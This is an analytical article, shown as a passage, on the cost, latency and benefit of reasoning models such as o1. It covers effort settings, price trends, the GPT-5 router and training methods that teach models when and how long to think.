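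The policy cut the median model's cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, compared with always using the top setting. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. But four of the eight models cost more on that benchmark, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88% more. Its low-effort attempts therefore can't have been much cheaper than its high-effort ones.

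The policy could not have solved fewer tasks than the top setting, because Sun and colleagues calculated its results from existing runs and credited it with every task solved at either setting. A fairer comparison gives every policy two attempts, as in the DeepSWE results below. Costs are per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
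| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Two attempts at xhigh effort solved the most tasks. For GPT-5.6-sol, starting at low effort instead reduced the share of tasks solved by about 3 percentage points and the cost by 37%. The table also shows that, when the first attempt failed, a second attempt at xhigh solved far more tasks than a second attempt at low.

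All these figures assume a perfect check of whether the first attempt was right. With no such check, a user would have to decide whether to pay for a second attempt without knowing if one was needed.

### Where more effort clearly helped

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests an agent that designs heating experiments to measure a material's thermal properties. The agent analyses the results with a simulator that may leave out some of the physics, and for each property it gives a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Before the main test, the researchers registered a prediction that Claude Opus 5.5 would do better at its maximum effort than at its default.

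Opus did much better when it thought longer. On 38 tasks with missing physics, the share of its ranges that contained the true value rose from 62% to 93%, and a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses improved 23-fold. Opus also identified the missing physics in 93% of runs, up from 35%. It wrote about 76,000 tokens per task instead of 3,500, although the next lower setting did as well at about half the cost.

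Long reasoning did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models did not detectably improve at their highest reasoning settings, though two of the three hardly reasoned for longer. Qwen3.8, also an open model, wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, and the ranges it gave contained the true value only 38% of the time.

More reasoning effort can help one model and hurt another on the same problems. In *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models looked at images from inside a piece of apparatus and had to work out which six operations someone had performed on it from outside. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning may lead a model to notice more details in the images without interpreting them correctly.

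### Experiments on o1 itself

Most of these experiments used models other than o1. Gema and colleagues tested o3 and o3-mini, and Sun and colleagues tested models from 2026. s1 learned by imitating another model's reasoning, without o1's kind of reinforcement learning, so it may be worse at using extra tokens. Two earlier experiments varied how long o1 or o1-preview reasoned, and in both the model did better with more reasoning.

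o1-preview had no effort setting, so *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) used two prompts, one of which told the model to spend longer reasoning. That prompt produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with them across a range of medical tests. The difference in wording may have contributed. In the same study, putting example questions in the prompt made o1-preview use more tokens than a prompt tailored to the task, yet its accuracy was lower.

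In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), o1 solved 29.1% of software problems at high effort for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort for $400. Another test ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which measures how much the model reasons instead of acting. This solved 27.3% for $800, more than three quarters of the gain from high effort at 57% of the price, without checking which attempt was correct.

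## What do the extra tokens cost in money and waiting time?

For o1, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, including the hidden reasoning. GPT-4o cost about $2.50 and $10 in early 2025, according to *Frontier Models*, an online guide for developers. Both of o1's prices were therefore six times GPT-4o's. The bill for one request is

input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

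The sample usage record in OpenAI's guide lists 75 tokens for the request, 1,024 for the reasoning and 162 for the answer. The table shows what that request would cost with o1, and with GPT-4o if it gave an equally long answer without reasoning first.

| | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 75 tokens | $0.0011 | $0.0002 |
| Reasoning, 1,024 tokens | $0.0614 | none |
| Answer, 162 tokens | $0.0097 | $0.0016 |
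| Total | $0.0723 | $0.0018 |

The o1 request costs about 7 cents, 40 times as much as the GPT-4o request. o1's higher prices multiply the bill by 6, and the reasoning tokens multiply it by a further 6.7. The gap would be smaller if GPT-4o showed some working in its visible answer, as chat models often do with hard questions.

Hard questions cost o1's users much more than 7 cents. Using all 25,000 tokens that OpenAI advised newcomers to reserve would cost $1.50, and a response at o1's limit of 100,000 tokens would cost $6.

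### The bill for seven benchmarks

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, ran seven popular benchmarks on a range of models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports what some of these tests cost.

| Model | Tokens produced | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | over 44 million | $2,767 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | not given | $1,485 |
| o3-mini, high effort | not given | $345 |
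| o1-mini | not given | $141 |
| GPT-4o | about 5.5 million | $109 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not given | $81 |

o1 produced 8 times as many tokens as GPT-4o and cost 25 times as much. To separate the effect of more tokens from that of dearer tokens, we can multiply each token count by each model's output price.

| | At GPT-4o's $10 per million | At o1's $60 per million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's 5.5 million tokens | $55 | $330 |
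| o1's 44 million tokens | $440 | $2,640 |

The extra tokens multiply the cost by 8 (down a column), and the higher price per token multiplies it by 6 (across a row). Together they make o1's output 48 times as expensive.

The actual bills differ by a factor of only 25, and input tokens can't fully explain the difference. Subtracting output charges leaves $127 of o1's bill, enough for 8.5 million input tokens, and $54 of GPT-4o's, enough for 21.6 million. But the two models should have received much the same questions. Artificial Analysis may have tested GPT-4o at an older, higher price, or run some tests a different number of times. The article doesn't divide the bills into input and output, so the public figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

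Anthropic charged the same per token for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but testing the newer model with reasoning cost 18 times as much. The difference gives a rough idea of what the extra tokens cost.

OpenAI has not explained why o1's tokens cost six times as much as GPT-4o's. If the two models were the same size, each token would take about the same computation, apart from the extra attention computation that long texts require. Long chains of reasoning also occupy memory that could serve other customers. These two effects don't obviously explain the sixfold difference in price, so o1 may have been a larger model, or OpenAI may have taken a larger profit margin.

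Later prices suggest that reasoning models don't have to cost more per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of changes in AI prices, reports that the per-token price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters. It attributes the drop to competition from DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per million output tokens in early 2025, a third less than o1, but o1-pro cost $600, ten times as much as o1.

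High running costs also make it harder for outsiders to check developers' results. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 to test 12 reasoning models, or $433 each, and about $2,400 to test more than 80 other models, or less than $30 each. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 on ARC-AGI at its highest setting.

### Why longer reasoning means a longer wait

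Because each token depends on those before it, a model can't start on the 500th token of a chain until it has chosen the 499th. The time for one response is roughly

time to read the request + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / tokens per second

At an illustrative 100 tokens per second, the 162-token answer takes less than 2 seconds to write, or about 12 seconds with its 1,024 reasoning tokens. A 25,000-token response takes about 4 minutes, and a 100,000-token response takes about 17 minutes.

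More chips can shorten the time per token by sharing the calculations within each layer. Developers can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. But neither method lets separate groups of chips generate the two halves of a chain at the same time.

Separate attempts can run at the same time, which shortens the wait. If a model makes 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, then with enough chips, all of them finish in about 100 seconds at the same illustrative speed. A single chain with the same total of 640,000 tokens would take 1 hour and 47 minutes. The token bill would be about the same either way.

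Hiding the reasoning makes the wait more noticeable. A chat model can show the first words of its answer almost immediately, so the user can read while it writes the rest. With o1, the answer can't begin until the reasoning ends. Willison noted that o1-preview did not support streaming at launch, so developers could not display the answer as the model wrote it.

ARC Prize reported that o1-preview took 70 hours to attempt its 400 public puzzles, 140 times as long as the 30 minutes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took. However, the table on the same page lists average times of 4.2 minutes per puzzle for o1-preview and 0.3 minutes for the other two, which is only 14 times as long. Running several puzzles at once would explain how GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes, and limits on the number of requests may have slowed o1-preview. The smaller ratio is probably closer to the difference in waiting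 time for a single answer.

Huang and Wang's sentiment tests give a fairer comparison, because they mostly used the same models with and without reasoning. Responses with reasoning took 1.8 to 54 times as long, but the answers contained only a few words, so almost any reasoning would greatly lengthen the response.

For agents, the total number of tokens is a poor guide to the wait. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, measured an average of 94 minutes and $48 per task. One model, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, used four times as many tokens as another, Hunyuan hy4, but took only 9% longer per task. The counts include the history that an agent rereads at every step. A model can process input tokens in parallel, so they add less to the wait than output tokens do. The two models may also run at different speeds.

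Waiting can cost more than the tokens. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) converts waiting time into money using hourly wages. If someone earning $60 an hour did nothing else during the 4.2 minutes o1-preview spent on a puzzle, the wait would add $4.20 to the cost of solving it.

### Why the bill is hard to predict

A developer can estimate the cost of a request to a chat model from its length and the expected length of the answer. With a reasoning model, most of the cost may come from reasoning tokens, which nobody can count in advance. As a result, a model with a lower price per token can cost more to use than one with a higher price.

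Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on 11,872 questions in nine sets. They compared the cost of every pair of models on each set, for a total of 252 comparisons. In 55 of these (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 are an example.

| All nine sets | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
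|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $3 | $14 |
| Reasoning tokens | 208.7 million | 34.1 million |
| Cost of reasoning | $626 | $477 |
| Total bill | $643 | $527 |

Gemini's output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but Gemini wrote six times as many reasoning tokens. On one AIME problem about a lottery, both models used a similar method and got the right answer, but GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini wrote 11,749, which made Gemini's answer about 2.5 times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning from all the bills, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

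The reversal rate depends on which tasks and models the researchers choose. A May 2026 revision of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* reports a rate of 32% instead of 21.8%. That version covers 12 tasks, including some agent tasks, and adds GPT-5.4, so the higher rate doesn't show that reversals became more common between March and May.

The largest reversal, a factor of 28, is also a little misleading because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended thinking. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) also notes that Chen and colleagues tested each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. A model that costs more may also answer more questions correctly, and it might be the cheaper of the two at a lower setting.

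The same model can cost very different amounts to run on the same question. Chen and colleagues ran each AIME problem six times on each of three models. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest difference was 9.7-fold for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9-fold for GPT-5.2 and 2.0-fold for Gemini 3 Flash. A model samples its tokens partly at random, so an early token can lead to a short solution or a much longer one.

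The variation matters less to a company that sends many requests. Across repeated runs of one problem, the standard deviation of the token count averaged 29% of the mean. If runs vary independently, the average over 1,000 of them varies by about 1%. But real requests also differ in difficulty. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the cost per question was more than twice the mean on several tasks. An average over 1,000 such questions would vary by more than 6%.

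Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the cost of individual questions. Always guessing a model's average cost gave a typical error of 3.98 cents. Predicting from the question's length reduced the error only to 3.94 cents, since a short question can be very hard. Predicting from the costs of similar past questions reduced it to 3.06 cents.

Token use is even harder to predict for agents, because each step depends on earlier ones. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting token use, cites earlier research in which some runs of an agent task used up to 30 times as many tokens as other runs of the same task.

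### Is the extra cost permanent?

A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for reasoning tokens every time someone uses them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord considers this the main economic difference between improving a model through training and improving it through extra reasoning. He estimates that reasoning training added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Most of their headline results, however, took about 30 times as much inference compute.

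Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a chat model and $100 million on running it. By Ord's figures, turning it into a reasoning model adds $1 million to the training cost. If every request then uses 30 times as much compute, the running cost rises to $3 billion. The company could not spread this cost over more customers, because each new customer adds to it. In practice many requests need little reasoning, so the increase would be smaller.

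Epoch AI agrees that this cost can be significant at first but doubts that it will stay high. Developers can reduce it by training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and using better chips. On FrontierMath, for example, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score at about a third of the cost, even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

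Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of benchmark runs from their token counts and the prices at the time. Using models that offered the best combinations of score and cost, they estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a practice version of AIME. They also estimated a fall of about 5-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, but with so few data points, the cost may not have fallen at all. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better models and software, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

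A later estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI research on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. They find this cost falls about 13-fold a year on average. It falls fastest soon after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up.

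One of Roodman and Bye's examples uses a score close to o1's, 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, reaching that score cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye call the January 2025 model o3, but the release date they give is that of o3-mini.

If the price of reaching o1's original level of performance fell 13-fold a year, it would take about 16 months to cancel out a 30-fold increase in cost. At 5-fold a year, it would take just over two years. But short answers get cheaper too, so a long answer could still cost 30 times as much as a short one from the same model.

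Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. It also expects that models below a certain size will never be good agents, which would limit how cheap agents can become. However, *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 completed more of its 690 simulated office tasks than GPT-4 had in 2024, at about one-hundredth of the cost.

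### Why spending can rise while prices fall

Many customers move beyond o1's level of performance to newer models and harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. The exact rates are uncertain because the estimates rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

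Both trends are possible because each improvement can require much more computation than the last. Suppose the best model solves a task for $10 this year. Next year the same task costs $1, but a new model can solve a harder one for $50. Someone who only needs the original task solved pays a tenth as much, while someone who always wants the best result pays five times as much.

Extra spending also accounts for some of the improvement in scores. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, holding the cost constant made much less difference.

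The best results on agent tasks can be expensive. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks and cost $838 per solved task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer but cost about a sixth as much to run, and Hunyuan hy4 cost $19 per solved task.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares these costs with human wages by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need to do it. Using a chart from METR, he found that models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. They cost more per hour on longer tasks. The model o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks about 1.5 hours long, the length at which it succeeded only half the time.

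Ord finds moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs rise as they take on longer tasks. He adds that METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from o1's, so those models' true costs may be several times lower. Other analysts dispute that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people.

The cost of an average completed task is harder to establish than either of these trends. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied the prices of thousands of models, and its August 2026 version concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models had increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that conclusion in November.

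The data turned out to be too weak to support it. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had applied it to all earlier months. In one of the three revised estimates, the price per task, adjusted for model ability, rises 36% a year, but the margin of error runs from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's research, so they can't contradict its 13-fold figure.

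Zhu found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for ability. This decline is much slower than the one Epoch AI reports because Zhu follows prices across the whole market, while Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach a particular score. Zhu's estimate leaves out changes in the number of tokens models need.

| Measure | Trend per year | Source |
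|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | falls 5- to 13-fold | Gundlach and colleagues; Roodman and Bye |
| Running the best model on a benchmark | rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Price per token, adjusted for ability | falls about 40% | Zhu |
| Price per completed task, adjusted for ability | unclear | Zhu |

Total spending also depends on how much people use the models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Fortune compared this to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. The index doesn't separate the increase due to longer reasoning from the increase due to new customers or new uses.

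## Why did o1 not replace faster chat models, and what came instead?

In its launch documentation for the o1 models, OpenAI wrote that they were "not intended to replace GPT-4o in all use-cases", and it planned to keep developing the GPT series alongside them. It recommended o1-preview for complex problems in science, mathematics and programming, and its announcement gave the examples of annotating cell sequencing data, working out formulas for quantum optics, and building workflows with many steps. It told developers to stay with GPT-4o for applications that needed images, calls to outside software or consistently fast replies.

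o1-preview could not handle images or call outside software because OpenAI had not yet added those features, which have little to do with reasoning. Access was also limited. Subscribers could send it 30 messages a week at first, and 50 from 17 September 2024. Willison noted that developers could use it only if they had already spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also excluded the new models from batch processing, which gives a discount on requests that can wait up to 24 hours. This exclusion was awkward because work that can wait overnight is the best use for a slow model.

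Most of these limits soon disappeared. The version of o1 that OpenAI released to developers in December 2024 accepted images and could call outside functions, and OpenAI's page for the model later listed streaming as well. Replies were still slow because o1 generates reasoning tokens before it answers.

Even people who knew o1 well had trouble finding uses for it. Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the models, wrote at launch that it was hard to find questions that o1 got right and GPT-4o got wrong, and whose answers he could check himself. Willison expected to keep using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most purposes.

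OpenAI later advised developers to combine the two kinds of model. Its guide *Reasoning best practices* calls reasoning models "the planners" and GPT models "the workhorses". In one example of a shop handling a refund request, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it sort the order details and find the returns policy, and o3-mini then decides whether to accept the return. The guide also includes customer testimonials. SafetyKit, which checks products sold online, reported that accuracy on its hardest image classification tasks rose from 50% with GPT-4o to 88% with o1. OpenAI chose these testimonials, so they show that large gains were possible in business use but not how common such gains were.

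### When is reasoning worth paying for?

Extra reasoning is worth buying when

gain in the chance of success × value of success > added cost + cost of waiting

The value of success is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one. If reasoning lowers the chance of success, its expected benefit is negative, so it isn't worth using even if it's free.

The table compares two hypothetical tasks, a hard calculation that takes 25,000 reasoning tokens and a routine question that takes 1,000. Reasoning raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on the calculation but only 1 point on the question. The 50-point gain is realistic, since o1 beat GPT-4o by more than 60 points on AIME. The table uses o1's output price of $60 per million tokens, a speed of 100 tokens per second, and a user who earns $60 an hour and does nothing else while waiting. It leaves out the cost of the prompt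 and the visible answer.

| | Hard calculation | Routine question |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the chance of success | 50 points | 1 point |
| Cost of the reasoning tokens | $1.50 | $0.06 |
| Cost of waiting | $4.17 | $0.17 |
| Reasoning pays if a right answer is worth more than | $11.33 | $22.67 |
| The same, if nobody is waiting | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| The same, at a hundredth of the price, with someone waiting | $8.36 | $16.73 |
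| The same, at a hundredth of the price, with nobody waiting | $0.03 | $0.06 |

If a correct calculation is worth $100 to an engineer, reasoning is worth far more than it costs in every row. If a right answer to the routine question is worth $1, a 1-point gain in accuracy is worth one cent, less than the 6 cents the tokens cost at o1's prices, so the chat model is the better choice. At a hundredth of that price, the tokens cost 0.06 cents and reasoning is worth using, but only if nobody is waiting for the answer, because a ten-second wait still takes about 17 cents' worth of someone's time.

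Cheaper tokens therefore make reasoning worthwhile for a lot of routine background work, but they change much less for conversation. The user also still has to estimate the gain before seeing either answer, which is the hardest part of applying the rule.

### GPT-5's automatic router

On the day it released o1-preview, OpenAI wrote that it was working to have ChatGPT automatically choose the right model for each prompt. Until that happened, subscribers picked a model from a menu, and few picked a reasoning model.

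GPT-5, released in August 2025, made the choice between models automatic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly chooses between them. The router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needs tools, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Users can only react to mistakes they notice, so some wrong answers from the fast model may have counted as successes on the first two measures.

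Days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day. Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign that few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o.

| Plan | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

Some people who didn't use reasoning models before GPT-5 might still have found them useful. They may not have known what the model names meant, or may have been saving their limited messages. But use was still fairly low after a router began choosing the model for them, with about three quarters of Plus users not using a reasoning model on a given day.

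The launch went badly. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and developers complained of worse performance, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman acknowledged that the automatic switcher had at times made GPT-5 perform significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon brought back a manual choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking and, according to The Decoder, temporarily allowed 3,000 Thinking messages a week, which was 100 times o1-preview's first limit.

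In November 2025, OpenAI moved part of the decision about how long to reason into the models. GPT-5.1 Instant could reason longer on hard prompts, and GPT-5.1 Thinking spent less time on easy ones, according to TestingCatalog.

A month later, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributed the change mainly to impatience, since reasoning models can take several minutes and most users don't want to wait. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed it to saving money. Both explanations are plausible, and they correspond to the two terms on the right of the decision rule. On a free plan, though, OpenAI pays for the tokens while the user waits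 and gets the better answer, so a router that suits one may not suit the other.

Paying subscribers kept automatic switching for longer, but OpenAI made it less prominent. In March 2026 it moved the Auto function into a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. On 14 September 2026, just over two years after announcing that it was working on automatic model selection, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users, except for safety purposes, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It gave no reason in the notes. Business customers can still turn on a similar setting.

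### One model with several effort levels

Effort settings have lasted longer than the router. The December 2024 version of o1 introduced them for developers, and o3-mini, released a month later, offered three levels. These settings only adjusted how long a model reasoned before answering. Other companies then built single models that could also answer without reasoning first, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3.

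ChatGPT's menu now works in much the same way. In June 2026, OpenAI replaced the list of model variants with levels of effort, TheWinCentral reported. It dropped only the lightest thinking mode, which fewer than 1% of paid subscribers had reportedly used. The table shows the levels for paying users in late October 2026, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Level | Model | Plans |
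|---|---|---|
| Instant | GPT-6 Sol | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Medium and High | GPT-6 Sol | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Extra High | GPT-6 Sol | Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Pro, Business, Enterprise |

So the same model gives both the quickest answers and most of the carefully reasoned ones. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, which answers immediately unless they press the Think button.

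GPT-6 can also begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add further findings later. This gives the user something to read during the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. If further reasoning overturns the early part of the answer, the user may already have acted on it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was phasing out the separate lines of reasoning and chat models in ChatGPT. On 28 May 2026, it announced the retirement of the reasoning model o3 and the chat model GPT-4.5, which its *Model Release Notes* list among older models with limited usage.

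### How training creates effort levels

OpenAI has not explained how it trains its models to follow effort settings. In its openly released gpt-oss models, a developer sets the effort by writing "Reasoning effort: low", "medium" or "high" in the instructions that precede the conversation. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, thinks the GPT-5 models probably work similarly. The same words would have little reliable effect on a model that had not been trained to connect them with a particular length of reasoning.

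Developers can teach that connection in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model on examples in which each effort label comes with a chain of thought of suitable length. The other is to include the label during reinforcement learning and charge the model for each token it writes. Thinking Machines Lab used the second method for its open model Inkling. It has not published the exact reward, but Raschka describes the general idea, which amounts to

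reward = score for the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the requested effort, and λ(e) is the charge per token, which is high for low effort and low for high effort.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 80% of the time with 10,000, and a correct answer scores 1. If the penalty at low effort is 0.05 per thousand tokens, the short chain averages 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and the long one averages 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so training favours the short chain. If the penalty at high effort is a tenth as large, the averages are 0.59 and 0.75, and training favours the long chain. This is the same decision rule as before, with the developer's penalty in place of the price and the wait.

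Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, used fixed token budgets instead. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response scored 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response that exceeded its budget scored −1. Moonshot first trained a version with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which produced nine specialist models. It then trained a single model to imitate each specialist in that specialist's area and at its effort level.

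A model trained only under tight token budgets may lose the ability to use a long chain of reasoning. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot alternated between training with a budget and training without one. It applied the budget to a problem only once the model could solve it fairly reliably. In a test on a related model, this method cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

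Some models also accept a hard limit that cuts their reasoning short, as in the s1 experiments. Qwen3's developers found that it could answer from unfinished reasoning without being trained to. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to do this by cutting chains of thought at random points and pairing them with the original answers.

Methods for controlling reasoning effort spread quickly among open models. In August 2025, *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues) reported that open-source developers had largely failed to reproduce effort settings like those of gpt-oss, and offered a recipe for doing so. Less than a year later, Raschka compared published methods from six families of open models.

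### Can a model learn when to think?

An effort setting still leaves the user to decide how much the model should reason. Researchers have tried to train models to decide this themselves. In a recent attempt, *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took a small model of 1.5 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They first had a reference model attempt each problem several times, and recorded its success rate and average response length.

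During training, a correct answer earned a bonus on top of the ordinary reward. The model got the whole bonus if it answered without reasoning. If it reasoned first, it kept the share

exp(−α × T / τ)

where T is the number of tokens it wrote, τ is the average length from the earlier attempts, and α is 0.9 times the earlier success rate. On a problem that the reference model always solved, a correct chain of average length keeps 41% of the bonus. On one that it solved one time in ten, the same length keeps 91%. The model therefore has a strong reason to be brief on easy problems and hardly any on hard ones.

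The table compares the resulting model with the starting model and two others trained on the same problems. AdaptThink also learned to choose between thinking and answering immediately, while DeepScaleR was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each score is the share of problems that a model got right in at least one of three attempts. GSM-Plus consists of school-level word problems.

| Model | GSM-Plus | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
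|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| AdaptThink | 83.6% | 716 | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

Shim and colleagues emphasise that their model gained 10 points on AIME while using 28% fewer tokens than the starting model. But DeepScaleR, which wasn't trained to decide when to think, scored about the same on AIME with fewer tokens, so most of the improvement there probably came from additional mathematics training. The benefit of the new method is clearer on the easy problems, where it matched DeepScaleR's score with 23% fewer tokens. AdaptThink saved far more tokens on both sets but was somewhat less accurate than DeepScaleR, especially on AIME.

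Other methods also shorten reasoning but lose a little accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) used a length penalty that adapts to the problem. It shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, it shortened responses by 40% and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. If a response normally takes 10,000 tokens at $1 per million, a 28% cut saves 0.28 cents. Losing 1.6 points of accuracy for that saving makes sense only if a right answer is worth less than about 18 cents, or if someone is waiting for the response.

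All of these methods have trouble judging a problem's difficulty in advance. Shim and colleagues could measure it during training because they had several attempts at every problem and knew the right answers. A deployed model has neither for a new question. *E1*, a paper on controlling effort, raises the same objection to having users set an exact number of tokens, since they would need to know how hard the problem is. It instead trains a model to follow a relative level of effort, so that the number of tokens at the maximum level still varies with the problem.

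Similar questions can need very different amounts of work. A person asked for three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 29 can quickly find 3, 1 and 1. Nobody had an answer to the same question about 42, with negative numbers allowed, until 2019, and each of the three numbers has 17 digits. This difference in difficulty isn't apparent from the wording. A model that judges difficulty before it starts reasoning has only a single pass through its layers to do it, and sometimes the only way to find out how long a solution takes is to try to find one.

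This may be why models in Sun and colleagues' tests chose their own effort level no better than chance, and why checking a low-compute first attempt worked better. A failed attempt is better evidence of a question's difficulty than the question itself.

A reasoning model has an advantage over a router here because it can start on a problem and stop early if the problem turns out to be easy, while a router must choose a model before any work has begun. o1 already did this to some extent, since it reasoned much longer on some problems than on others. Deciding whether to reason at all is still difficult, and it matters most for quick questions, where even a short chain of reasoning can take longer than the answer.

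### Can a reasoning model be a general replacement?

Some objections to o1 as a general replacement for chat models arose because the product was unfinished, and they stopped applying within months. The stronger objections were that o1 cost several times as much per token, made people wait even for simple answers, and wrote no better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's preference test. These were good reasons to keep a chat model for everyday use in 2024.

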